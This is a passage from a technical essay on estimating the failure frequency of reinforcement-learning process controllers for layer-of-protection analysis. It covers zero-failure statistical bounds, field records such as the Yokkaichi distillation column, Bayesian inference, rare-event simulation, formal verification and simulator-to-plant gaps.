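Zhao warns that a change to the software, hardware, configuration or environment can invalidate a reliability claim. A new feedstock changes P. The column may still change product 50 times a year, but each changeover now involves temperatures and pressures that were rare or absent when the company estimated 0.002. The true figure might be lower or much higher, and the company can't tell which from the old evidence.

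Retraining changes F, so the estimate holds only for one version of the policy and one written description of the operating conditions. A new version might perform better on average and still fail in a situation the old one handled correctly. If that situation is common, the dangerous failure rate goes up even though every economic measure improves.

A policy that keeps learning in service has no fixed F. Adelard concludes that an assessor of such a system would have to demonstrate that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Continued learning can also overemphasize common data at the expense of extreme but critical conditions, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The column runs steadily for days between product changes, so a policy learning from its own operation would learn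 mostly from steady running. It could get better at that while its response to a rare upset got worse.

A company can keep most of the benefit by collecting data from the running plant, retraining offline and releasing each version through its normal review of changes. Each version then has a frequency that the company could at least try to estimate.

### Published attempts to put AI failures into LOPA

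*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) combines LOPA with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with conditional probabilities. The study uses "AI", including in its subtitle's "Human-AI Collaboration", to mean the ordinary control system, alarms, safety instrumented system and emergency shutdown.

The case study concerns overpressure in a gas-liquid separator. For the LOPA calculation, Wen assumes that some process deviation is always present and multiplies the failure probabilities of four layers: 0.01 for the control system, 0.1 for the operator, 0.01 for the safety system and 0.01 for manual shutdown. The result is 1 in 10 million. A failure probability of 0.01 gives the control system ten times the credit that IEC 61511 allows for an ordinary BPCS. The Bayesian network, which includes more causes of equipment failure and human error, gives between 7.6 and 110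 in a million, about 76 to 1,100 times the LOPA result.

Wen took the "AI failure" probabilities in the network from expert judgement and OREDA, a database of offshore equipment reliability. They cover items such as sensors, actuators, power supplies and communications. The entry closest to a wrong decision is "model uncertainty", with a probability of 2.69% to 5.63%. Network communication, input/output connections and insufficient storage have the same range, which suggests that it is a generic estimate and not a count of bad decisions. Wen also lists the absence of machine-learning controllers as a limitation. The study therefore gives analysts no number to use for a learned policy. A later paper, Wen and Khan (2024), *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*, addresses a different risk, disagreements between people and AI.

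*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adds HAZOP guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift", and works through a conceptual LOPA for a self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. Chambers works in HSE's Science Division, but the presentation doesn't necessarily reflect HSE policy. HSE is researching AI in process safety and plans to publish new guidance on AI as part of its 2026/27 work.

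In one of Chambers's scenarios, drift causes a navigation error and the vehicle hits something. The initiating event frequency is 0.1 per year, and four layers reduce it to 1 in a million per year, against a target of 1 in 100,000 per year. Chambers does not derive the 0.1. If drift caused such an error once a year, the vehicle would only just meet its target, and if it did so once a month, the vehicle would miss it by a factor of 12. A constant frequency is also an odd fit for drift, which tends to get worse until somebody corrects it.

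## How much can failure-free operation prove?

A company that can't calculate how often a policy will fail can still run it and count the failures. Ten years without a failure is stronger evidence of a low failure rate than one month, and a short calculation shows how much stronger.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently, at a constant average rate λ. The chance of seeing none in a time T is then e^(−λT). A high rate makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against high rates. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have produced the clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

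e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T.

If a loop runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate λ is about 3/T. To show that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit in clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511, a company therefore needs 3 ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or about 34 years. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 54 years, because the probability of at most one failure, e^(−λT) × (1 + λT), falls to 5% when λT is 4.74.

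The policy on the invented column is allowed only 0.05 failures a year, because hardware and human failures account for the rest of the loop's 0.1. Showing that the policy meets this limit would take 60 years of operation without a failure. Even a policy that fails once a century on average, a fifth of the allowed rate, has only a 55% chance of running that long without failing.

One year without a failure gives an upper limit of 3 failures a year at 95% confidence. A less cautious analyst might accept 70% or 50% confidence, but the limits would then be 1.2 and 0.7, still well above 0.1.

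The same arithmetic shows why an absence of accidents proves so little. Gruhn (2020), in *ISA/IEC 61511 is more than statistical calculations*, objects to managers who conclude that a plant is safe because it has run for 15 years without an accident. Fifteen years without an accident give an upper limit of 0.2 accidents a year, while the column's owner tolerates 0.00001. Loop failures are far more frequent than ruptures, so a company has some chance of measuring its first LOPA input by counting them.

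### The controller at Yokkaichi

The best-documented learned controller in a chemical plant runs a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' site in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. This description comes from *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, which supplied the controller.

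Yokogawa developed the reinforcement-learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers trained the policy on a simulator, checked it against past and live plant data, and then let it set the valves for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reported almost a year of operation with no problems, through changes of about 40°C in outside temperature, and announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. It was still running in December 2025, according to a Yokogawa consultant cited in Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

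The policy has always operated alongside other barriers. Control Global describes rule-based limits on its actions, with the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems still active beneath them. Operators can switch the policy off and return to conventional control. Case studies published in 2021 by Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) include an earlier version of the design, in which the policy could only advise and an operator made the final decision. Its output range matched the equipment's safe operating specifications. Before the policy took direct control, operators spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted.

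Little evidence on interventions has been published. Yokogawa said in 2022 that "basically, no human intervention was required" during the 35 days, and Control Global reports no manual takeover. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls operators phoning several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Neither company has published how often the rule-based limits, the alarms or the operators have had to correct the policy since then. The peer-reviewed papers that Yokogawa cites for the algorithm concern a simulated vinyl acetate plant.

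If the 35 days were free of dangerous failures, the 95% upper limit is 3 ÷ 840 per hour, or about 31 failures a year. Counting adjustments instead of hours doesn't lower this limit, because it only divides the same evidence into smaller units. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the trial contained 3,360 adjustments, which gives an upper limit of about 0.0009 failures per adjustment. A year contains 35,040 adjustments, so the limit is still about 31 failures a year.

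Four years without a failure would lower the limit to 0.75 a year. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), the Yokogawa consultant put the period at close to three years, perhaps counting from the formal adoption. Three years would give a limit of 1 a year. Sakura's phrase "model-related" also excludes failed sensors and stuck valves, so the 0.75 figure would apply to the policy and its rule-based limits, and an analyst would have to add the hardware and human contributions.

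It is also unclear how long any one version has run. According to Yokogawa's undated customer story, a new version started in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after a shutdown, and *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) says it needed no retraining. These accounts conflict unless they refer to different shutdowns. If the version did change, the 35-day trial is evidence about a policy that no longer runs. Excluding those 35 days barely changes the result, but losing four years of operation to a later update would change it considerably. Plant staff say in the customer story that they are already building a new model.

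### What the bound does to the safety function

The hypothetical column needs a risk reduction factor equal to 100 times the loop's yearly failure frequency. The table shows the result when an analyst uses the 95% upper limit for the whole loop as that frequency.

| Record without a dangerous failure | Upper limit, failures per year | Risk reduction factor needed | Chance of this record if the loop really fails once a year |
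|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 31 | 3,100 | 91% |
| 1 year | 3 | 300 | 37% |
| 4 years | 0.75 | 75 | 2% |
| 10 years | 0.3 | 30 | under 0.01% |
| 30 years | 0.1 | 10 | practically none |

With one failure-free year as evidence, the safety function must reduce risk by a factor of 300 instead of 10, which raises the requirement from SIL 1 to SIL 2. With the 35-day record, the requirement is nominally SIL 3, but a loop that failed 31 times a year would trigger the safety function too often for the low-demand scale to apply.

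The analyst enters 3 failures a year because the evidence can't yet exclude that rate, though probably nobody at the company would believe the loop fails that often. A critic could fairly call this too cautious and prefer the 50% limit of 0.7 a year. That would still require a risk reduction factor of 70, seven times what the customary 0.1 a year requires.

The last column is more encouraging, because four years without a failure are strong evidence that a loop fails less than once a year. A record like the one claimed for Yokkaichi would therefore be useful evidence if it were also failure-free under LOPA's definition. A 35-day trial is much weaker evidence, since a loop that fails once a year on average would pass it nine times out of ten.

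The company also has to specify the safety function before the policy takes control, when the policy has no operating record. A failure-free first year might later justify a less demanding function, but by then the company has already bought the stronger one.

### Takeovers and near misses

All these limits depend on the failure count really being zero. A takeover that prevented a dangerous pressure counts as a loop failure, even though the pressure never became dangerous.

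Suppose operators on the column took over six times in the first year. If none of the six events would otherwise have become dangerous, the upper limit stays at 3 failures a year. If one would have, it rises to 4.7, and if all six would have, to 11.8. The required risk reduction factor rises from 300 to 470 in the second case and to 1,180 in the third, which is in the SIL 3 band. The plant's record of accidents and trips would be the same in all three cases.

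Deciding which takeovers count is hard because a takeover changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss this problem for a monitor that can override a self-driving car. A safe stop doesn't show that the car needed to brake. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the takeover, as Schwall and colleagues did with data from cars on public roads. For the column, an engineer could load the readings from just before the takeover into a simulator and let the policy continue. The result depends on the simulator's accuracy, so a doubtful takeover is best counted as a failure.

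The log also has to show what kind of error occurred. In Salako and Muhammad's invented example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor couldn't tell the two kinds apart. They find that such coarse data can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to be cautious. On the column, an entry such as "operator took over, valve position abnormal" doesn't show whether the policy had wrongly opened the cooling-water valve or wrongly closed it, and only the second error is dangerous.

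A period when the policy only advises operators, like the six months at Yokkaichi, can also produce evidence at lower risk. Engineers can count the recommendations that operators rejected and work out what each would have caused. This record provides little evidence about swings that build up over a series of the policy's own actions, because operators interrupt the series whenever they reject a recommendation.

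### Can plants pool their records?

Thirty-four columns could accumulate 34 years of operation in one year. The zero-failure bound would then be 10⁻⁵ per hour, provided the columns are similar enough to count as repeated trials of the same thing.

Few plants have records to contribute so far. ENEOS, the oil company that owns ENEOS Materials, developed two other AI systems with the software company Preferred Networks for its Kawasaki refinery. The first has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023. It adjusts 9 valves and uses 363 sensors for its predictions, according to ENEOS (2023). The second has run a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024, adjusting 13 valves and using as many as 930 sensors (ENEOS, 2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both as in regular operation.

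Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Early results included a 10% to 15% cut in amine and steam use and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. A detailed evaluation was still under way. None of these announcements states how many failures or takeovers occurred.

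If all four installations had run without interruption or dangerous failure up to December 2026, they would have accumulated a combined 12 years or so of operation. Pooling those years would give an upper limit of about 0.25 failures a year, still above the 0.1 that analysts routinely assume for a PID loop. Pooling would also be hard to defend because the systems were trained differently and the units they control have little in common. In FDMA's 2021 case studies, the ENEOS system was trained by supervised learning on historical plant data, while Yokogawa's was trained by reinforcement learning on a simulator.

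A standard product will make records easier to collect. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), AI functions became standard in the CENTUM control system with the release that went on sale on 19 November 2026. But if each customer trains a policy on a simulator of its own plant, as at Yokkaichi, 34 customers will have 34 different policies. Their combined record would be useful mostly as evidence about the training method and the people who apply it, and it wouldn't put an upper limit on the failure rate of the next policy.

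Pooling a year of operation from identical policies on identical columns adds hours, but it may not reveal failures that need rare weather or old equipment, however many columns are included. If 34 such columns are all in one region, they share one summer, and their combined record includes no once-in-ten-years heatwave. None of the columns would have a condenser that had fouled for five years, either.

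Pooling data from successive versions at one plant raises a similar problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that using data from earlier versions of machine-learned software is likely to be infeasible because the models are so hard to explain. Salako and Muhammad cite newer methods that carry some evidence across a change, but one of these assumes that the change was an improvement, and a company that retrains its policy would need grounds for that assumption. Frequent updates make it harder to gather enough evidence. The product in appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) updates its model of the plant at regular intervals to learn new control strategies, so each version may run for only a short time.

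### What a Bayesian estimate adds

Engineers rarely begin with no information, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine what they already believe with the operating record. The starting belief is called the prior. A convenient prior for a failure rate acts like an imaginary record of a failures in b years. After n real failures in t years, the average estimate is

(a + n) ÷ (b + t).

Suppose the analyst starts with a prior equivalent to one failure in ten years, the customary figure for a control loop. One year without a failure lowers the estimate from 0.1 to 1 ÷ 11 = 0.091 failures a year, and the 95% upper limit from 0.30 to 0.27. The new estimate is just below 0.1 and close to the 10⁻⁵ per hour in the standard almost entirely because of the prior, so the clean year is weak evidence that the policy is that reliable.

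With a prior of one failure in one year, the same failure-free year gives a very different estimate, 0.5 failures per year. The choice of prior affects the estimate far more than the data do until the plant has run for many years.

The industry's long experience suggests that 0.1 per year, the rate behind the ten-year prior, isn't far off for a well-kept conventional loop, even though nobody derived it from a count of failures. But that experience is little guide to a learned policy. An analyst who uses the ten-year prior for the whole loop is therefore assuming, with little evidence, that the network is as reliable as conventional parts such as the valve.

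It would be more honest to use separate priors for the policy and for the hardware and human contribution. The hardware and human contribution on the column can stay at 0.05 a year, which the site's records support. For the policy, the analyst might start with a prior of one failure in one year. After one clean year, the loop's total is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 a year, which needs a risk reduction factor of 55. After four clean years, it is 0.25 a year, which needs a factor of 25. The policy's prior is still a judgement, but a reviewer can see it and argue with it.

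Gruhn uses Bayesian reasoning to make estimates less optimistic. In his example, engineers calculate a risk reduction factor of 5,000 for a safety function, counting only random hardware failures. Once he includes how well the plant manages safety, the factor falls so far that even SIL 2 may be hard to achieve. The same approach could raise a policy's estimated failure rate at a site that retrains often or documents changes poorly.

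### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can justify an entire prior. They might have good evidence for one statement about the failure rate and no opinion on the rest. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains how to use such partial beliefs. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with that statement, and reports the least favourable result.

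For example, suppose an assessor has grounds for 90% confidence that the column's policy fails no more than 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. The company wants to claim that it fails no more than 0.05 times a year, which is its allowance. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.02, the worst rate that the belief permits. It puts the other 10% just above 0.05, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. After T clean years, the confidence in the claim is at least

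0.9e^(−0.02T) ÷ [0.9e^(−0.02T) + 0.1e^(−0.05T)].

This confidence is 90.3% after one year, 92.4% after ten and 95% after about 25. The zero-failure bound takes 60 years to reach 95%, although the two 95% figures mean slightly different things because the bound doesn't give a probability that the claim is true. Starting from 50% confidence, reaching 95% would take about 98 years. The method therefore shortens the wait only for a company that already has strong evidence from another source, such as simulation or experience with very similar policies.

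The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. If the company wants to predict that the next year will be free of failures, the most worrying policy is one reliable enough to have survived so far but bad enough to fail soon, since a terrible policy would probably have failed already. Salako and Muhammad call the method's conservatism relative, because a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

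Their calculation assumes that successes and failures are independent, with the same chance of failure each time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax this assumption by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous execution failed. According to the 2025 paper, even small departures from independence can matter a great deal. Successive days of operating a distillation column are not independent, since today's feed and weather usually resemble yesterday's, so a week without failures in mild weather may provide little more evidence of reliability than a single day without failures.

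### The older argument about testing

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone could not establish the extremely low failure rates expected of the most critical software, such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for flight-critical airliner systems. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years.

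A control loop's limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour is 10,000 times less demanding. Demonstrating it requires 34 years of failure-free operation, which is too long for one new policy on one column, but a fleet of truly similar columns could accumulate that time. The 1993 argument therefore doesn't rule out the customary LOPA figure for a learned controller in principle. It would apply in full to a claimed rate several powers of ten lower.

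Conservative Bayesian inference is one response to the problem because it uses evidence gathered before the test. Another is "confidence bootstrapping", which Bishop and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars and Salako and Muhammad summarize in their 2026 paper. The operator deploys the system in stages and uses the system's record so far to predict safe operation for only a limited period ahead. Exposure stays small while the evidence is weak, then grows as failure-free operation accumulates.

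In a simple version for the column, an assessor treats all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand. The chance of s more failure-free years after T failure-free years is then T ÷ (T + s). After one failure-free year, the chance of another is only 50%, but the chance of a failure-free month is 92%. A plant manager could therefore reasonably approve the policy one month at a time, with a review before each renewal. The LOPA table would hardly change, though, because an 8% chance of failure each month is still nearly one failure a year.

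## What can simulation and formal verification add?

A product change on a real column takes hours, but a computer might simulate one in a minute. Simulation can therefore quickly estimate the policy's chance of failing at each change. Multiplying that chance by the number of changes a year gives the yearly failure rate. By the zero-failure bound, 1,500 changes without a failure support a chance of at most 0.002 per change, at 95% confidence. At 50 changes a year, the invented column would take 30 years to reach 1,500, while a processor that simulates one change a minute would take 25 hours.

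Meeting the policy's allowance of 0.05 failures a year takes 3,000 failure-free changes, or about two days of computing.

Other kinds of episode need their own runs. Suppose the column also starts up four times a year. After 4,000 changes and 1,000 start-ups without a failure, the upper limits are 50 × 0.00075 = 0.0375 failures a year for changes and 4 × 0.003 = 0.012 for start-ups. Their sum, 0.0495, is just within the allowance. Either limit could be wrong, so the confidence in their sum may be as low as 90%.

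These figures hold only if engineers draw the conditions of each run, including the weather, the feed and the sensor noise, at random from the operational profile. A deterministic policy does the same thing whenever conditions are identical, so 3,000 identical runs provide no more evidence than one.

### Estimating a small chance

The procedure above is plain Monte Carlo, which draws the conditions, runs the simulation, and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. With N runs and a failure chance of p, the typical relative error is about 1 ÷ √(Np). *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) points out that this error grows as failures become rarer. Measuring a chance of 0.001 to within 10% takes about 100,000 runs. LOPA doesn't need that precision, so plain Monte Carlo is enough for a company with a fast simulator.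 But if a detailed model takes an hour per change, even 3,000 runs take 125 days on one processor.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correcting for the exaggeration. If P(x) is the real probability of situation x and Q(x) is its probability in the simulations, the estimate is

failure chance ≈ (1 ÷ N) × Σ w(xᵢ) × F(xᵢ), with w(x) = P(x) ÷ Q(x),

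where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose hot weather coincides with light feed in 1% of the column's product changes, and engineers use that combination in half of 1,000 runs. Each such run has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. If 50 of them fail and no other run does, the estimated chance is 50 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001. Plain Monte Carlo would have produced about one failure in 1,000 runs, which is too few for a useful estimate.

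In importance sampling, the proposal distribution Q may miss a kind of failure altogether. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) compared several methods on four simulated systems: a pendulum, a car near a pedestrian, and two aircraft collision-avoidance systems. The true failure probabilities were between 2 and 7 in 100,000, and each estimate used 50,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo was off by 28% to 81% on average. The paper's own version of importance sampling, in which a neural network chooses disturbances based on the system's current state, was off by 6% to 18%.

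An older technique, the cross-entropy method, found only the pendulum's falls to one side and underestimated the failure probability by 54%. Its ten repetitions agreed closely, so their spread did not reveal the error. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the same problem in a test case with three failure regions, where a competing method missed the third. Missing a failure region makes the estimated failure probability too low, which is an unsafe error in LOPA.

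One remedy is to draw a fraction α of the runs from the suspected failure region and the rest from the ordinary profile, as Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) do in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. This caps each run's weight at 1 ÷ (1 − α), so they can calculate an upper confidence limit as well as an estimate. In their test on a simulated quadrotor, a million runs gave an upper limit of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling. The true chance of failure was about 0.0137. The gain was small, partly because their map of the failure region was incomplete.

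Subset simulation splits a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. Engineers might run 1,000 product changes and keep the 100 with the highest peak pressures. They slightly vary the conditions of those 100 to produce 1,000 runs that all reach at least the lowest of the 100 peaks, then again keep the highest tenth. If the runs reach the dangerous pressure after five steps, the estimated chance is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. That takes roughly 5,000 runs, while plain Monte Carlo would need a million to produce about ten failures. The method finds failures through near misses, so it could overlook a network that controls the pressure well until one odd combination of readings makes it shut the water valve.

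### Searching for failures

Some methods look for failures without estimating how often they occur. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses disturbances to find the most likely path to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports using the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the developers, and the results became part of the certification case.

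A search that finds a failure can put a lower limit on the failure rate, but a search that finds none can't put an upper limit on it, because it didn't sample conditions at random. Suppose a search shows that the column's policy fails in conditions that accompany 1 product change in 200. The policy then fails at least 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25 times a year, which is five times its allowance, so the company has to retrain it and start the 3,000 clean runs again.

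The ACAS X researchers also searched for failures relative to a baseline, the existing collision-avoidance system. A company could do the same with its old PID controller as the baseline. If only the learned policy mishandled a disturbance, the replacement would have introduced that failure.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification can rule out failures across a range of conditions, including those that no simulation sampled. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains one form, reachability analysis, for neural controllers. Engineers start with a box of possible states, such as every column pressure from 1.9 to 2.1 bar combined with every feed temperature from 60°C to 70°C. Software uses the controller and a mathematical model of the plant to calculate a new box that contains every state the column could reach one time step later. It repeats this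 for each further step. If none of the boxes includes a dangerous pressure, the controller cannot cause one in the model from those starting states within the time steps calculated.

The boxes have to be larger than the true set of states, because that set is too hard to calculate exactly, and the excess builds up with each step. If each step made the box 5% too wide, it would be almost 19 times too wide after 60 steps. It might then include dangerous pressures that the column could never reach, and the engineers would have proved the column neither safe nor unsafe. According to *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), researchers can also calculate bounds for all the steps together, and the choice between the two methods is a trade-off between how tight the bounds are and how much computation they take.

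A barrier certificate avoids following the plant step by step. It is a function h of the plant's state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. Engineers try to prove that, from every safe state, the policy's action gives

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state), with α between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.1, a margin of 1 can shrink to 0.9 and then to 0.81, but it cannot become negative. Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The distance to the dangerous pressure is usually unsuitable, because a column that is boiling hard may be heading towards that pressure while its current pressure is still normal. Devarakonda and colleagues describe a related use in chemical process control, where barrier functions restrict a controller's actions to safe ones.

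The number of state variables seriously limits formal verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results of a friendly competition between verification tools for neural-network control systems. Familiar benchmarks in this field include pendulums, cruise control and a quadrotor, which have about a dozen state variables at most, while a realistic column model can have 50. Tools often split a box of states into smaller boxes to get tighter bounds. Halving the range of every variable produces 4,096 boxes for 12 variables and about 10¹⁵ for 50.

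A proof also assumes limits on the disturbances. Suppose engineers prove the column's policy safe for cooling water between 10°C and 25°C, and plant records show that the water gets warmer than 25°C twice a year. If the model is right, the policy can fail only on those occasions, so at most twice a year. If simulations of warm-water episodes then show a failure in 1 out of 50, the estimate drops to 0.04 failures a year. The proof lets engineers bound the failure frequency using temperature records the plant already has, which is easier than estimating it from the network directly.

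### An experiment on a polymerization reactor

Devarakonda and colleagues call the formal link between process safety and safe reinforcement learning a key but untapped research question. They cite three levels of safety for reinforcement learning controllers: the policy is encouraged to respect a limit, respects it with high probability, or never breaks it. The first level is usually implemented as a penalty during training, which gives an analyst no failure rate to use.

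In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia used such penalties on a simulated industrial reactor with ten state variables and three control inputs. They trained 288 policies to control the reactor directly, using 96 combinations of training settings for each of three objectives. They tested each policy on 50 batches, and only 58 policies finished all of them. Of those 58, only two broke the process limits in less than 5% of the states they passed through. The better one broke them in 1.54% of states, about six times per batch.

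They also trained networks to choose the 14 settings of an operating recipe, such as feed rates and PID tuning constants. The best policy for each objective broke no limits in 50 batches and finished more than an hour sooner, on average, than a manually tuned recipe. The experiment is good evidence that keeping the conventional structure helps, but it is weak evidence of a failure rate, because 50 batches without a breach only show that a policy breaks a limit in at most 6% of batches. A reactor that made 200 batches a year could still break its limits in 12 of them, though most of those breaches might not count as dangerous failures in LOPA.

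Choosing the best of many policies can also make the chosen one look safer than it is. If 100 policies each broke a limit in 2% of batches, about 36 of them would get through 50 batches without a breach by chance. A company that picks one of those 36 needs fresh runs to estimate the policy's breach rate.

### The gap between simulator and plant

The main objection to all this evidence is that the real column may behave differently from the model. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, show that even a modest difference can cause failures. Their controller for a small wheeled robot was designed to allow for modelling errors, but not random ones. In a more realistic simulator with random variation, the robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. A failure chance of 4.4% at each product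 change would give the column 2.2 failures a year.

Dietrich and colleagues give a similar example for cars. They began with a set of distances and speeds from which a car braking at 8 metres per second squared should never hit the car ahead. When they assumed gentler braking of 3 metres per second squared, about 0.8% of those starting conditions led to a collision.

Sangeerth and colleagues measure the gap by comparing the simple model with the realistic simulator at many states and actions. They then calculate a bound on the average difference and design a controller that tolerates a disturbance of that size. A company could try the same with plant data, but it would have few records from the states that matter most, because operators keep the column well away from dangerous pressures.

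Testing a policy on the simulator used to train it provides even weaker evidence. Suppose the simulated condenser is always clean. The policy may learn to save water by leaving the valve nearly closed, which works in the simulator but fails on a fouled condenser. The test also uses a clean condenser, so the policy passes however many times the company runs it. Training can even steer the policy towards such errors, because it reinforces whatever earns a high reward in the simulator. A second simulator, built by different engineers from different data, would catch some of them, though both simulators may use the same textbook equations and share their errors.

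Many simulators also leave out equipment faults. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a tougher test for a learned airspeed controller. The test combines a switch to a different aerodynamic model with throttle limits, noisy readings, delayed actions and a sudden change of target. Engineers could likewise test the column's policy with a sticky valve and delayed pressure readings.

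Engineers can get a frequency from such tests only by combining the results with real fault rates. For example, a policy that reads ten instruments faces about 0.15 instrument faults a year. If one fault in five leads the policy to take a dangerous action in simulation, instrument faults cause 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 loop failures a year. The analyst should then check that the hardware part of the failure budget doesn't already include these failures.

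### How much weight should simulated evidence have?

One option is to count each simulated year as a fraction of a real one. The column's 3,000 simulated changes represent 60 years of operation. The table shows the result of adding those years to a prior of one policy failure in one year, if no run failed.

| Value of a simulated year | Estimated policy failures per year | Risk reduction factor needed |
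|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 105 |
| 1% of a real year | 0.63 | 68 |
| 10% of a real year | 0.14 | 19 |
| A full year | 0.016 | 7 |

The limit in clause 8.2.2 would raise the last factor to about 9. The percentage determines the answer, and nobody has a good way to choose it. A company can also cancel a fixed 90% discount by doing ten times as many simulation runs, which reduces the statistical uncertainty but doesn't make the simulator any more accurate.

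It is better to state the doubt about the simulator separately. Let d be the probability that the simulator is seriously wrong about dangerous behaviour, r the failure rate that the simulations support, and s the rate to expect if the simulator is wrong. Then

policy failures per year = (1 − d) × r + d × s.

Suppose engineers are 95% sure of the simulator and think that a policy tested on a bad simulator might fail once a year. With r = 0.05 from 3,000 clean runs, the policy's rate is about 0.10 a year, and the column needs a risk reduction factor of 15. A million clean runs would bring r close to zero, but the rate would still be 0.05 a year, which is the policy's whole allowance. A formal proof that uses the same plant model can't bring the rate below 0.05 a year either. If the engineers are 80% sure, the rate is at least 0.2 a year and the column needs a factor of at least 25.

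Field data can reduce the doubt about simulation results. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) ran neural-network policies for a robot arm on the same tasks in reality and in simulation. They estimated real performance by averaging the scores from many simulations and adding the average difference between the paired real and simulated scores. With 60 pairs and several hundred extra simulations, they needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. In a case where real and simulated scores were uncorrelated, the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

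The method works much less well for rare failures. If all 50 product changes in a year succeed both in the plant and in simulation, the chance of a real failure that the simulator doesn't predict could still be as high as 3 ÷ 50 = 0.06 per change. That is 3 failures a year, the same upper limit that the plant's record gives without simulation.

Engineers can learn more from the same 50 changes by comparing measurements, such as peak pressure and settling time, with the simulator's predictions. A simulator that predicts every peak to within 0.05 bar deserves more trust than one that predicts only that each change will succeed. But all 50 changes succeeded, so the comparison tests the simulator only at ordinary pressures, and its accuracy near dangerous pressures remains largely unknown.

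## What happens to the frequency when the controller runs close to its trip points?

A policy can pass every test described so far and still make the safety function act more often. Suppose it holds the invented column steady, but at a higher pressure than before. Because the pressure is now closer to the trip setpoint, ordinary disturbances are more likely to push it there and make the safety function shut off the steam, even though nothing has failed.

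### Why optimizers run close to limits

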